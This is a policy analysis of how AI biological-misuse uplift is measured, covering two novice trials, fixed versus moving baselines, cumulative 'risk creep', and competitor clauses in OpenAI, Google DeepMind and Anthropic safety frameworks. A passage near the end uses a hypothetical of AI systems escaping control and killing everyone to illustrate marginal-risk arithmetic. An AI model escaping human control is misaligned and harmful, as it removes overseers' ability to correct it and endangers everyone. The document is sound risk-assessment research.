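Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) achieved this, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and separate forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting doubled odds of success.

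The other outcomes favour AI slightly. In growing human cells, the task with the most successes among the central three, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% and 62.5%), but this comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 stages across the tasks after the first, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached that stage.

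Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the most informative figure in the trial, but it assumes the tasks are related samples of laboratory work. It also describes novices using mid-2025 AI, and the researchers warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

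Participants in both the control group and the AI group named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Sterile technique and judging whether cells look healthy are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. A baseline described as "search engines or textbooks" might therefore leave out the resource these novices found most helpful.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

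Zhang and colleagues published a trial in the same month with a very different result. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems done entirely on a computer, such as troubleshooting questions and coding exercises with simulated laboratory equipment. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours. The control group could use ordinary search and other information sources, and avoided Google's AI summaries by using the "Web" tab, which shows only links. The other group could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

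Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But that interval is for an odds ratio, and their accuracy estimates, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, give a ratio closer to 3.5. Either figure is a large uplift. Novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it on a virology troubleshooting test, and 41.3% and 10.4% on a test about handling human pathogens.

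AI-assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on at least some of the same tests. Some of the novices' apparent advantage may come from the extra time.

One task set, a long virology problem, showed no uplift. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, too close to tell apart. The researchers had given all the novices the published paper that describes the method. Zhang and colleagues think this changed the task from finding the right literature to interpreting one paper, which would explain why the AI group had no advantage. If they are right, giving the control group one paper removed most of what AI contributes to this kind of problem. The result supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it comes from a single task set that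 had some grading problems.

### Why the two results differ

The two trials tested models of almost the same generation on people with similarly little experience, so differences in models or experience explain little of the gap.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Written questions and coding |
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time | Up to 156 hours in total | Up to 13 hours per task |
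| AI summaries in search | Firewalls blocked them | Participants switched to the "Web" tab |
| Success without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | Just over 17% |

The difference most likely comes from the kind of work. A novice can copy a correct answer from a chatbot into a form without understanding it, and Zhang and colleagues found that about 80% of the people with AI asked it directly for answers to key questions. In a laboratory, the novice also has to carry out the procedure. The models in the laboratory trial gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes on assembling DNA, which required exact sequences and the right supplies.

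The length of an experiment could also matter. Over eight weeks, a control group can watch more videos and try again after failing, so an advantage that is large on the first afternoon may shrink. The laboratory trial weakly supports this, because the AI group was faster at growing cells but the groups finished closer together on most other measures.

The outcome measures differ too. Hong and colleagues counted a person as successful only if they completed three difficult tasks, so nearly everyone could fail even if the model helped at every stage. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer separately, which makes a partial benefit much easier to see.

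A threshold based on whether a model *enables* a novice to make a weapon is closer to the laboratory measure. But the laboratory trial gave both groups equipment and materials they would otherwise have had to obtain, so it measures how much AI adds for a novice who already has a working laboratory. Most companies' baselines assume the actor has less than a working laboratory.

### When the control group meets AI anyway

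Control participants who use AI raise the control group's score and so lower the measured uplift. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 30% with it, so the true uplift is 20 percentage points. If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses the model and benefits fully, the measured uplift is (1 − *c*) × 20 points. The trial would measure 19 points if 5% of the control group cheated, which hardly matters, but only 10 points if half of it did.

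Hong and colleagues asked their control group afterwards whether they had used AI during the study. Of the 76 participants, 65 said never, two said once, two said occasionally and seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four who said they had used AI changed none of the conclusions. Even if the seven who gave no answer had also used it, at most 11 of the 76, or about 14%, did so, unless others lied. AI use in the control group would also shrink a measured uplift towards zero without reversing it, so it cannot explain why the control group did slightly better on the main outcome.

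Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. Their platform logged every request to the models it hosted, but could not detect someone using a chatbot elsewhere. They argue that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because most were staff working in person for hourly pay with no bonus for good scores. A few participants found the questions from two of the public tests online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one test and asked people working on the other not to look at the answers.

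Control participants can also benefit from AI without breaking the rules if they learned from it before the experiment. Hong and colleagues gave all 153 participants the same four-hour lesson in using AI before assigning them to groups, so their skill with chatbots was roughly equal at the start. Within the control group, each additional standard deviation of reported AI experience was associated with 1.35 times the odds of growing cells successfully. The interval runs from 0.84 to 2.17, so there may be no true effect. Participants also reported how much they had used AI, not how much biology they had learned from it.

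Zhang and colleagues had ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternate between working with and without AI over two months. This lets researchers compare each person with themselves, which is valuable in such a small group. But participants may have carried over what they learned from AI, since someone who has a chatbot explain a virology concept for one question still understands it when answering the next without a chatbot. Any carry-over would make the measured uplift too small.

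AI inside ordinary search is the hardest to keep out. A "Web" tab works only if participants select it for every search. A firewall does not depend on participants' memory, but researchers have to know in advance which services to block, and AI features now appear in places that few people would think of as chatbots. For example, Hong and colleagues blocked the AI answers on the forum site Reddit. Neither trial's filters could remove AI-written text from ordinary web pages, which is one reason no experiment can fully recreate OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

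Whether any of this counts as contamination depends on the baseline wording. Microsoft's baseline includes the AI tools available now, so an evaluator following it should leave the summaries on and also give the control group a good open-weight model. OpenAI, Zhang and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues withheld language models from their control groups. Their results are therefore evidence about uplift compared with having no chatbot, and they cannot show how much a new model adds for someone who already has one. Among the published trials, Anthropic's come closest to testing that, because they include its own older models.

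### What Vaccaro and colleagues recommend

According to Vaccaro and colleagues, past trials suffer from small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods that prevent comparison. They propose testing at least three conditions: people without AI, AI without people, and people with AI.

The AI-only condition shows whether people add anything. If people with a model score no better than the model alone, they may only be passing on its answers. On the pathogen test in Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with AI scored 41.3% and the models alone averaged 41.1%. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3% while models alone scored 49.2%, so these novices would have done better to submit a model's answers unchanged. A trial that recorded only the novices' scores would underestimate what a person who trusted the model more could do.

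Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to vary the conditions that are likely to increase uplift. People may get more from a model if they have practised with it, or if it has extra tools, more computing time or special training for the task. Practice deserves attention because about 40% of the AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial never uploaded an image for a model to examine, even though judging images is part of the work. However, heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much.

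Vaccaro and colleagues treat missing a real effect as more dangerous in this field than claiming a false one, which reverses scientists' usual priority. They therefore recommend recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. They also advise against strict corrections for running many tests at once, because those corrections can hide real risks, and want researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected results.

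A result that is not statistically significant does not show that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers set limits in advance and check whether the data rule out effects outside them. In Hong and colleagues' main result, for example, 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded. If AI had made success five times as likely, about 25 would have. The interval for the ratio ends at 2.62, so the trial gives good evidence against a fivefold uplift under those conditions. It cannot rule out a doubling, which would have meant about 10 successes and lies inside the interval. Whether the result is reassuring therefore depends on the limit the researchers set.

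Zhang and colleagues' results would also fall on opposite sides of a fivefold limit. AI raised scores by a factor of 5.4 on the virology troubleshooting test and by a factor of 4 on the pathogen test. Both increases are large, and it would be odd to treat one as worrying and the other as harmless because of exactly where the limit is set.

They also propose that government AI institutes keep a secure register where researchers record their plans before collecting data. Public registration, which Hong and colleagues used, prevents researchers from changing their main outcome after seeing the results, but a public plan for a more sensitive trial could contain dangerous information.

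Their proposal for stand-in tasks is less developed. They want researchers to describe each task by features such as its complexity and the knowledge it requires, and to check whether uplift on a harmless task predicts uplift on similar tasks. They suggest that the harmless task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on the similar tasks, which could leave almost three-quarters unexplained. The full procedure also requires measuring uplift on the dangerous tasks, which the stand-ins were meant to avoid. Researchers can therefore check the method only on tasks that are safe enough to run, and then hope that it carries over to the dangerous ones.

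### Benchmark scores in place of control groups

Human trials are much slower than model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 while Hong and colleagues were running their laboratory sessions. They published their results six months after the last session, and by then the models they had tested were no longer the best available. Anthropic made the same complaint about a long laboratory trial when it explained its 2026 policy rewrite.

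Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmarks, standard sets of questions that a model can answer without any human participants. Using past trials, researchers would fit an equation of the form

*U* ≈ β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + β*ₙB**ₙ*

where *U* is the uplift ratio, each *B* is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight estimated from the trials. A developer could then put a new model's scores into the equation, and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift was too high. At present there is very little to fit it to. Their review contains nine uplift ratios from five studies, which used different tasks and scoring, and only OpenAI's GPT-4 trial released its data.

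Companies already rely on benchmarks without such an equation. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra used knowledge tests with an indicative pass mark of 80%. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Google asked experts in an earlier assessment of its Gemini models to judge the accuracy of answers to 50 adversarial questions. This tests the model but not what anyone could do with it. Anthropic still reported a human uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but a model can receive a high-risk rating without a human control group.

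Replacing a control group with a benchmark changes the baseline, even if the company's policy keeps the same words. The virology troubleshooting test compares models with expert virologists who had a search engine and up to half an hour, but no AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model beat 94% of them. A threshold about novices instead compares a beginner who has the model with a beginner who has only the baseline tools.

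In the two trials from February 2026, models that did well on written biology tests also helped novices score much higher on them, but the same generation of models barely changed how many novices completed the central laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues conclude that strong results on knowledge tests may overstate what AI adds in a physical laboratory.

A low benchmark score is more useful than a high one. A model that knows little biology is unlikely to teach a novice much, so a company can skip the human trial. Anthropic's models already pass most of the company's quick biology tests, so it can no longer use them to tell which models need a human trial.

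## What happens to measured uplift when the baseline moves?

The invented actor from earlier succeeds 5% of the time with search engines and textbooks, and 8% with a model added. Suppose four better models follow, and the same kind of actor succeeds 12%, 17%, 23% and 30% of the time with them. The task and the actor's skill, time and money stay the same. An evaluator can compare each model with the original 5%, a pre-AI baseline, or with the model before it, a moving baseline.

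### Five models and two baselines

| Model | Success | Ratio to no AI | Points above no AI | Ratio to previous model | Points above previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.6 | 3 | 1.60 | 3 |
| 2 | 12% | 2.4 | 7 | 1.50 | 4 |
| 3 | 17% | 3.4 | 12 | 1.42 | 5 |
| 4 | 23% | 4.6 | 18 | 1.35 | 6 |
| 5 | 30% | 6.0 | 25 | 1.30 | 7 |

Suppose the company requires stronger safeguards once a model doubles the actor's chance of success. Model 2 and every later model cross that threshold when compared with the pre-AI baseline. No model crosses it when compared with the previous model, and each release falls further short than the last.

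A moving baseline also makes the result depend on how often companies release models. If nobody had released Model 2, the evaluator would have compared Model 3 with Model 1. Model 3's 17% is 2.1 times Model 1's 8%, which crosses the threshold. Releasing the same progress in two smaller steps avoids crossing it. This can happen unintentionally, since frequent small releases are already normal.

The ratios in the fifth column multiply to 6, the same as the total rise from 5% to 30%. Anyone could therefore work out the total from the five assessments, but only if every developer in the line published a result, on the same task and with similar volunteers.

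In 1,000 attempts, Model 1 adds 30 successes to what the actor could do before, and Model 5 adds 70, even though the ratio to the previous model falls from 1.60 to 1.30. The ratio alone could make newer models seem less important, which is a good reason to follow the advice in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and state increases in absolute terms. This doesn't solve the problem of the moving baseline. No model adds more than 7 percentage points to the one before, so a threshold of 10 points would also never be crossed, although Model 3 is already 12 points above the pre-AI baseline.

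Differences can also look negligible when success is very rare, even if the model multiplies the risk. If a model raises the chance of a catastrophic attack from one in a million to ten in a million, the difference is 0.0009 percentage points, but the ratio is 10. Neither number is much use here without an estimate of how many people would try and how much harm one success would do.

### A baseline that trails by a constant lag

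A real attacker's alternative is often the best open-weight model, which is usually some months behind the best closed one. Let the actor's chance of success with the best closed model start at *p*₀ and multiply by a fixed factor *r* every month. After *t* months the chance is *p*₀*r*ᵗ. If open-weight models trail by *L* months, an actor with the best open-weight model has the chance that the closed model offered *L* months earlier, which is *p*₀*r*ᵗ⁻ᴸ. The uplift from the closed model is the ratio of the two:

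*p*₀*r*ᵗ / *p*₀*r*ᵗ⁻ᴸ = *r*ᴸ

The uplift climbs from 1 to *r*ᴸ during the first *L* months, because the open-weight models have not yet caught up with any of the progress. After that, the time *t* cancels out and the uplift stays at *r*ᴸ, however capable both kinds of model become.

If the success rate doubles every year, *r* is about 1.06, and a lag of four months gives an uplift of 2 to the power of one third, or about 1.26. With the best closed model, an actor who starts at 5% would succeed 10% of the time after one year, 20% after two and 40% after three. The uplift compared with no AI would therefore grow from 2 to 4 to 8 times, while the uplift compared with the best open-weight model would stay at about 1.26 times.

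A threshold of 2 is crossed only if the lag is at least as long as the time success takes to double.

| Time for success to double | Uplift with a 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.59 | 2.24 | 4.00 |
| 12 months | 1.26 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 24 months | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.41 |

Assuming a steady lag is a simplification, but it has some support. Casper and colleagues cite research that puts open-weight models consistently 6 to 12 months behind, although most of the newer measurements show a shorter lag. Assuming that success multiplies at a steady rate is much more doubtful. Nobody has measured that rate for weapons tasks, and a model can improve greatly on written tests without helping novices do any better in a laboratory.

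Under the formula, uplift over a trailing baseline depends on how fast closed models improve and how far ahead they are, not on how dangerous they have become. If a closed model's weights leaked, its measured uplift would immediately drop to 1, because attackers would already have the model. If open-weight developers slowed down, the measured uplift of closed models would rise even if those models had not changed.

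The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the same effect. As general resources improve, the relative impact of each new model "might stay constant or decrease", which can mask dangerous increases in absolute capability. The brief calls this a "shifting goalpost" and cites it as the reason for fixing a baseline year. It also notes that a fixed year may be too inflexible to last, and leaves open which baseline is right.

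In the yearly-doubling case, the gap does grow in percentage points. The open-weight model's success rate stays about 21% below the closed model's, so the closed model leads by about 2 points when it reaches 10% and about 8 points when it reaches 40%. If success rose by a fixed number of points each month instead of multiplying, the gap would stay constant and the ratio between the two success rates would shrink towards 1. An evaluator who does not know which kind of growth is happening cannot tell from flat uplift results whether the danger is stable.

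### The ceiling on ratios

Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so the largest uplift ratio any model can achieve is 1 divided by the baseline rate. An actor who starts at 5% could in principle succeed 20 times as often. One who starts at 30% can succeed at most 3.3 times as often, and one who already succeeds more than half the time cannot double their rate.

The fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues give as their example of a worrying effect is impossible once the baseline is above 20%. In the invented line of models, the baseline passes that point when Model 4 joins it at 23%. A company that compared each new model with the previous one and used a fivefold threshold could then release any later model without crossing it.

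Near the ceiling on the uplift ratio, a small ratio can hide a large change. If a control group succeeds 55% of the time and people with the model succeed 95% of the time, the ratio is only 1.7, but failures have fallen ninefold, from 45% to 5%. The 40-point difference reflects this better. Differences have a ceiling too, but it is further away, since a 10-point gain remains possible until the control group reaches 90%.

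Statisticians often avoid the ceiling by comparing odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this example, the odds rise from about 1.2 to 19, so the odds ratio is about 15.5. The odds ratio has no upper limit, but it is easy to misread as "15 times as likely to succeed", which is impossible for someone who starts at 55%.

If a control group succeeds more than half the time, the stand-in task may be too easy, in which case researchers should rerun the trial with a harder one. But the real task may also have become easy, and then a harder test would only hide the problem. If ordinary attackers with existing tools actually succeeded 55% of the time, that success rate would matter much more than how much the next model adds.

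### How small steps add up

Michael Chen and Jide Alaga make the general argument against a moving baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. Their post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it rises when a company releases a more dangerous model and doesn't fall if that release turns out to have been a mistake. They worry that each model may then look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

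Overall risk can grow even if every company measures uplift accurately and applies its threshold honestly. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of an actor's chance of success compared with the best existing model, and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.9. Starting from 5%, the chance rises to 9.5%, 18%, 34% and then 65%. All four releases pass the test, and so will every later model, because a 65% chance cannot double. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. It is especially firm about open-weight models, and calls it a slippery slope to make a release depend on comparison with the developer's previous one. Yet it also accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be valuable for judging what one release adds.

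The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, accepts much of this. It calls this accumulation "risk creep" and adds that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that small increases in marginal risk can add up to substantial increases in overall risk. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each company may reasonably judge its own contribution to be small.

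One developer's marginal risk can be far smaller than the total risk. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* originally argued that it should be only three to ten times smaller, because there are only three to ten frontier developers. A commenter gave a counterexample about AI systems escaping control. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. Whichever builds one first decides the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is about 89% with three developers and about 86% with two, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points.

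By symmetry, each of the three developers can truthfully say this about itself. Their three marginal risks add up to less than 9 points out of a total of 89, and the other 80 do not appear in any company's assessment. The probabilities are invented, and the post's author conceded that the original analysis had been too naive. But the commenter agreed with the author that this kind of calculation ignores the possibility that the developers coordinate, which is the only way any of them could reduce the total by much.

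Comparing something new with what already exists doesn't always have this result. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the baseline can't get worse. A new train also usually replaces an old one. *MARIA* (2025), a proposal for assessing AI systems without knowing their true error rates, is designed for a similar case, where an organisation replaces an existing process with an AI system and needs to check that the change doesn't add risk. A new frontier model, however, doesn't remove the earlier ones from the world, and company thresholds allow it to be somewhat more dangerous than they are, so comparing it with them is a much weaker safeguard.

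Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, be more transparent about risk factors, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Stating the baseline takes almost no effort and would resolve most of the ambiguities in the companies' current wording. Preparing to reduce aggregate risk is much harder, because a company can add safeguards to its own models but cannot reduce the risk from what others have already released.

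### Replies to the accumulation argument

One argument for moving baselines is that an old baseline exaggerates how much one company can prevent. Suppose that Models 1 to 4 are all open-weight, and the developer of Model 5 is deciding whether to restrict it. Perfect safeguards would reduce the actor's chance of success from 30% to 23%, not to the pre-AI 5%. Model 5 provides 25 points of uplift over the pre-AI baseline, but 18 of those would remain even if the developer never released it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* defends moving baselines on these grounds, arguing that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible.

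This is correct advice for the developer of Model 5. The problem is that it was also correct for the developers of Models 2, 3 and 4 at the time, and each of them made it a little more persuasive for the next developer.

The same framework also sets its precautions relative to the best closed models, reserving the most intensive testing and outside audits for open releases that exceed them. If open-weight models always trail by a few months, none would ever trigger those measures, even after the best closed models had become very dangerous.

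Another reply is that defences improve too. Better disease surveillance or faster software repairs could offset part of what attackers gain. Suppose that by the time of Model 5, defenders stop half of all attacks that would otherwise succeed. The actor with Model 5 then succeeds 15% of the time instead of 30%, and the actor without AI succeeds 2.5% of the time instead of 5%. Total risk halves, and the difference between the two actors falls from 25 points to 12.5. But the ratio is still 6, because stopping the same share of everyone's attacks doesn't change it. This is another reason to report differences. Even with the better defences, though, the success rate with Model 5 is three times the original 5%. To bring it back to 5%, defenders would have to stop five in every six attacks that would otherwise succeed.

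Defences could improve that much in some areas, but uplift trials do not measure this. Volunteers doing a harmless stand-in task face no spam filters, customs checks or disease surveillance, so their scores rise with the models whatever happens to the defences. Researchers would have to estimate the effect of better defences separately.

The last reply is that nobody knows how to estimate the total risk from frontier AI reliably, which makes it hard to apply a limit on total risk, even if that is the natural answer to a worry about total risk. Aviation and nuclear power do have such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the American aviation standard that failures preventing safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one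 below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can work with such figures partly because they have long records of how often components fail. Estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, according to the Forum, and the existing numbers often come from consulting experts.

The difficulty of measuring absolute risk is a good objection to an absolute limit, but it gives no reason to prefer a moving baseline to a fixed one. The usual argument for marginal risk is that comparisons are easier to make than absolute estimates, and this applies equally to a comparison with the tools of 2021 and to a comparison with last month's models. An evaluator who cannot say whether an attacker's true chance of success is one in a thousand or one in a million may still be able to say that it is six times what it was before AI.

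### Reporting both baselines

A company could publish both comparisons instead of choosing one. For Model 5, it would report that the actor succeeds 5% of the time with no AI, 23% with the best existing model and 30% with the new one. Readers could then calculate any ratio or difference. A human trial would need three groups instead of two, which would make it larger and slower, but Anthropic's trials with older Claude models already come close to this design. The no-AI group gets harder to assemble every year, so a company that wants a fixed comparison would benefit from reusing the same task and publishing the control group's raw scores.

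Publishing both figures does not settle which one should guide decisions. A company could put the 1.3 in its announcement and the 6 in an appendix. The Forum's description of how frameworks operate suggests using the two baselines for different decisions. Most frameworks have one threshold for whether a model has a dangerous capability, and another for whether the company may release or keep developing it once safeguards are in place. A fixed baseline suits the first decision, because whether a capability counts as dangerous should not change when a rival releases something. A moving baseline suits judging what a particular safeguard would achieve. According to the Forum, Anthropic's framework worked roughly like this in 2025, with a fixed 2023 baseline for the initial assessment and some allowance for other developers' models when assessing safeguards.

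This division has a flaw if decisions always end up following the moving baseline. Every new model would cross the fixed threshold, every company would then find that its own safeguards made little difference, and the fixed figure would not affect what anyone did. It would still be useful for showing governments and the public how much uplift had accumulated.

Both comparisons also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm a model could cause later, since people can retrain it and weaken its protections. It recommends "explicit delta evaluation triggers", events that would require evaluators to test again for what has changed. A triggered test would be useful for the baseline as well as the model, because retraining an open-weight model improves the tools that every later model is compared with.

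### Tracking the total separately

The alternative is for someone other than the individual company to track the total risk. In July 2024, NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended against restricting open-weight models at that time. It wanted the government instead to monitor risks across all such models and keep the capacity to respond quickly. The Benton Institute's summary of the recommendations, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, lists among them a set of risk indicators and thresholds, and an assessment of how long open models take to match leading proprietary ones. That lag, *L* in the formula above, indicates how much time defenders have to prepare after a capability appears in a closed model. But the lag can stay at four months while the total risk doubles every year, so a monitor that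 tracked only the lag would miss the increase.

Risk models can track the total more directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the two-step method of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to attacks ranging from phishing to ransomware against small companies, using a network of linked probabilities and a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It first estimates the risk without AI, then the risk if every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. The difference is the contribution of AI as a whole, whichever company's model the attackers use, so it includes any uplift that separate company assessments would miss. Repeating the estimates every year would show how that contribution accumulates. However, the inputs rely heavily on expert judgement, so a change of experts could easily be mistaken for a change in risk.

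Other proposals would attach consequences to the total. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, with the response to each specified in advance. *CENTRY* (2026) defines risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period, and sets a budget that limits how much each component may contribute. The budget covers one AI system, but the idea could in principle extend to all AI systems together.

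*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can verify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that companies' updated frameworks still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with figures tied to risk.

A shared budget would also need a rule for dividing it. Suppose a government decided that the invented actor's chance of success must not exceed 20%. The actor starts at 5%, which leaves a budget of 15 percentage points. Models 1 to 3 use 12 of them, so Model 4, which would add 6, would exceed the limit. Its developer would have to restrict it, although it adds only 2 points more than Model 2 did. That developer could fairly ask why the three earlier developers had been allowed to use most of the budget without restricting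 their models.

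## Can weaker safeguards at one company justify weaker safeguards at another?

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must decide which safeguards are enough, and a baseline can affect that decision too. If a rival already offers the same dangerous capability with fewer protections, the company may ask whether its own protections still reduce risk.

Thirteen organisations had published frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so through comparisons with existing tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further and wrote that their own safeguards could depend on what other developers do.

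### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI added a section called "Marginal risk" to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It covers the case where another developer develops or releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that this could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of danger, but only if:

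- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

The requirement to stay ahead of the rival sets no fixed minimum, because it falls when the rival's safeguards weaken. If OpenAI blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival blocked 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective. If the rival then fell to 20%, OpenAI could fall to 21%. The only other limit would be the judgement about overall risk, and OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase. That judgement also has to account for models that a rival has developed but not released, which give an outside attacker nothing unless someone steals them.

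Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The clause is narrower than that, because the rival's model must also have weaker safeguards and the three conditions must be met. But as Fortune reported, the clause does extend to the Critical level, where OpenAI's normal rule is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

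OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary decisions about safeguards. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it considers the model's capability, the associated risks, how well the safeguards work and the "baseline risk from other deployments". It assesses that baseline from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. This rule doesn't require OpenAI to confirm anything rigorously or to announce that a rival's conduct affected the outcome. The company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact parts of it.

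OpenAI uses two baselines for the same biological danger. It compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether the model is dangerous, and can then consider today's rival models when it decides what safeguards are sufficient.

### Google DeepMind's statements

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, the February 2025 version stated that the company's adoption of its protocols "may depend on" whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that line in September 2025 but kept the idea, writing that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. It also wrote that it may adjust its recommended security levels, for example if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

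That example concerns theft of a model's weights, where the argument is strongest. A thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. The example is also narrower than OpenAI's clause, because it applies only when the other model is publicly available.

### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025

The only exception in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was for emergencies. The company might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with government authorities.

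Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced this with a much broader exception, which Anthropic kept through version 2.2. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that its own models would then add only a small amount of risk. If it did lower them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

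Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to stay more protective than the rival or to rigorously confirm what the rival had done. But the exception was a footnote to the rules for changing the policy, so Anthropic's board would presumably have had to approve any lowering of the safeguards, in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body. Anthropic also promised to publish policy changes before they took effect.

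The main text was much firmer than the footnote and made no exception for competitors. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. Anthropic would also withdraw a released model that it could not adequately protect, even with interim measures.

### What replaced it in 2026

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made some of the company's commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic had previously committed to keep the absolute risk from its models at acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on competitors.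 In the current version, the first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it still has a significant lead |
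| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

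Neither commitment to delay covers the case that the old footnote described. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and one competitor protects its model badly. Anthropic has no lead, and not every competitor has strong safeguards, so Anthropic has not committed to delay. Under version 2.2 it would have had to pause unless it changed the policy, whereas under version 3 a pause would be voluntary.

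Under the earlier versions, the burden of proof meant that doubt about a model pushed Anthropic towards more protection. The new commitments to delay apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so doubt about them leaves it with no obligation to delay. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it will not have enough information.

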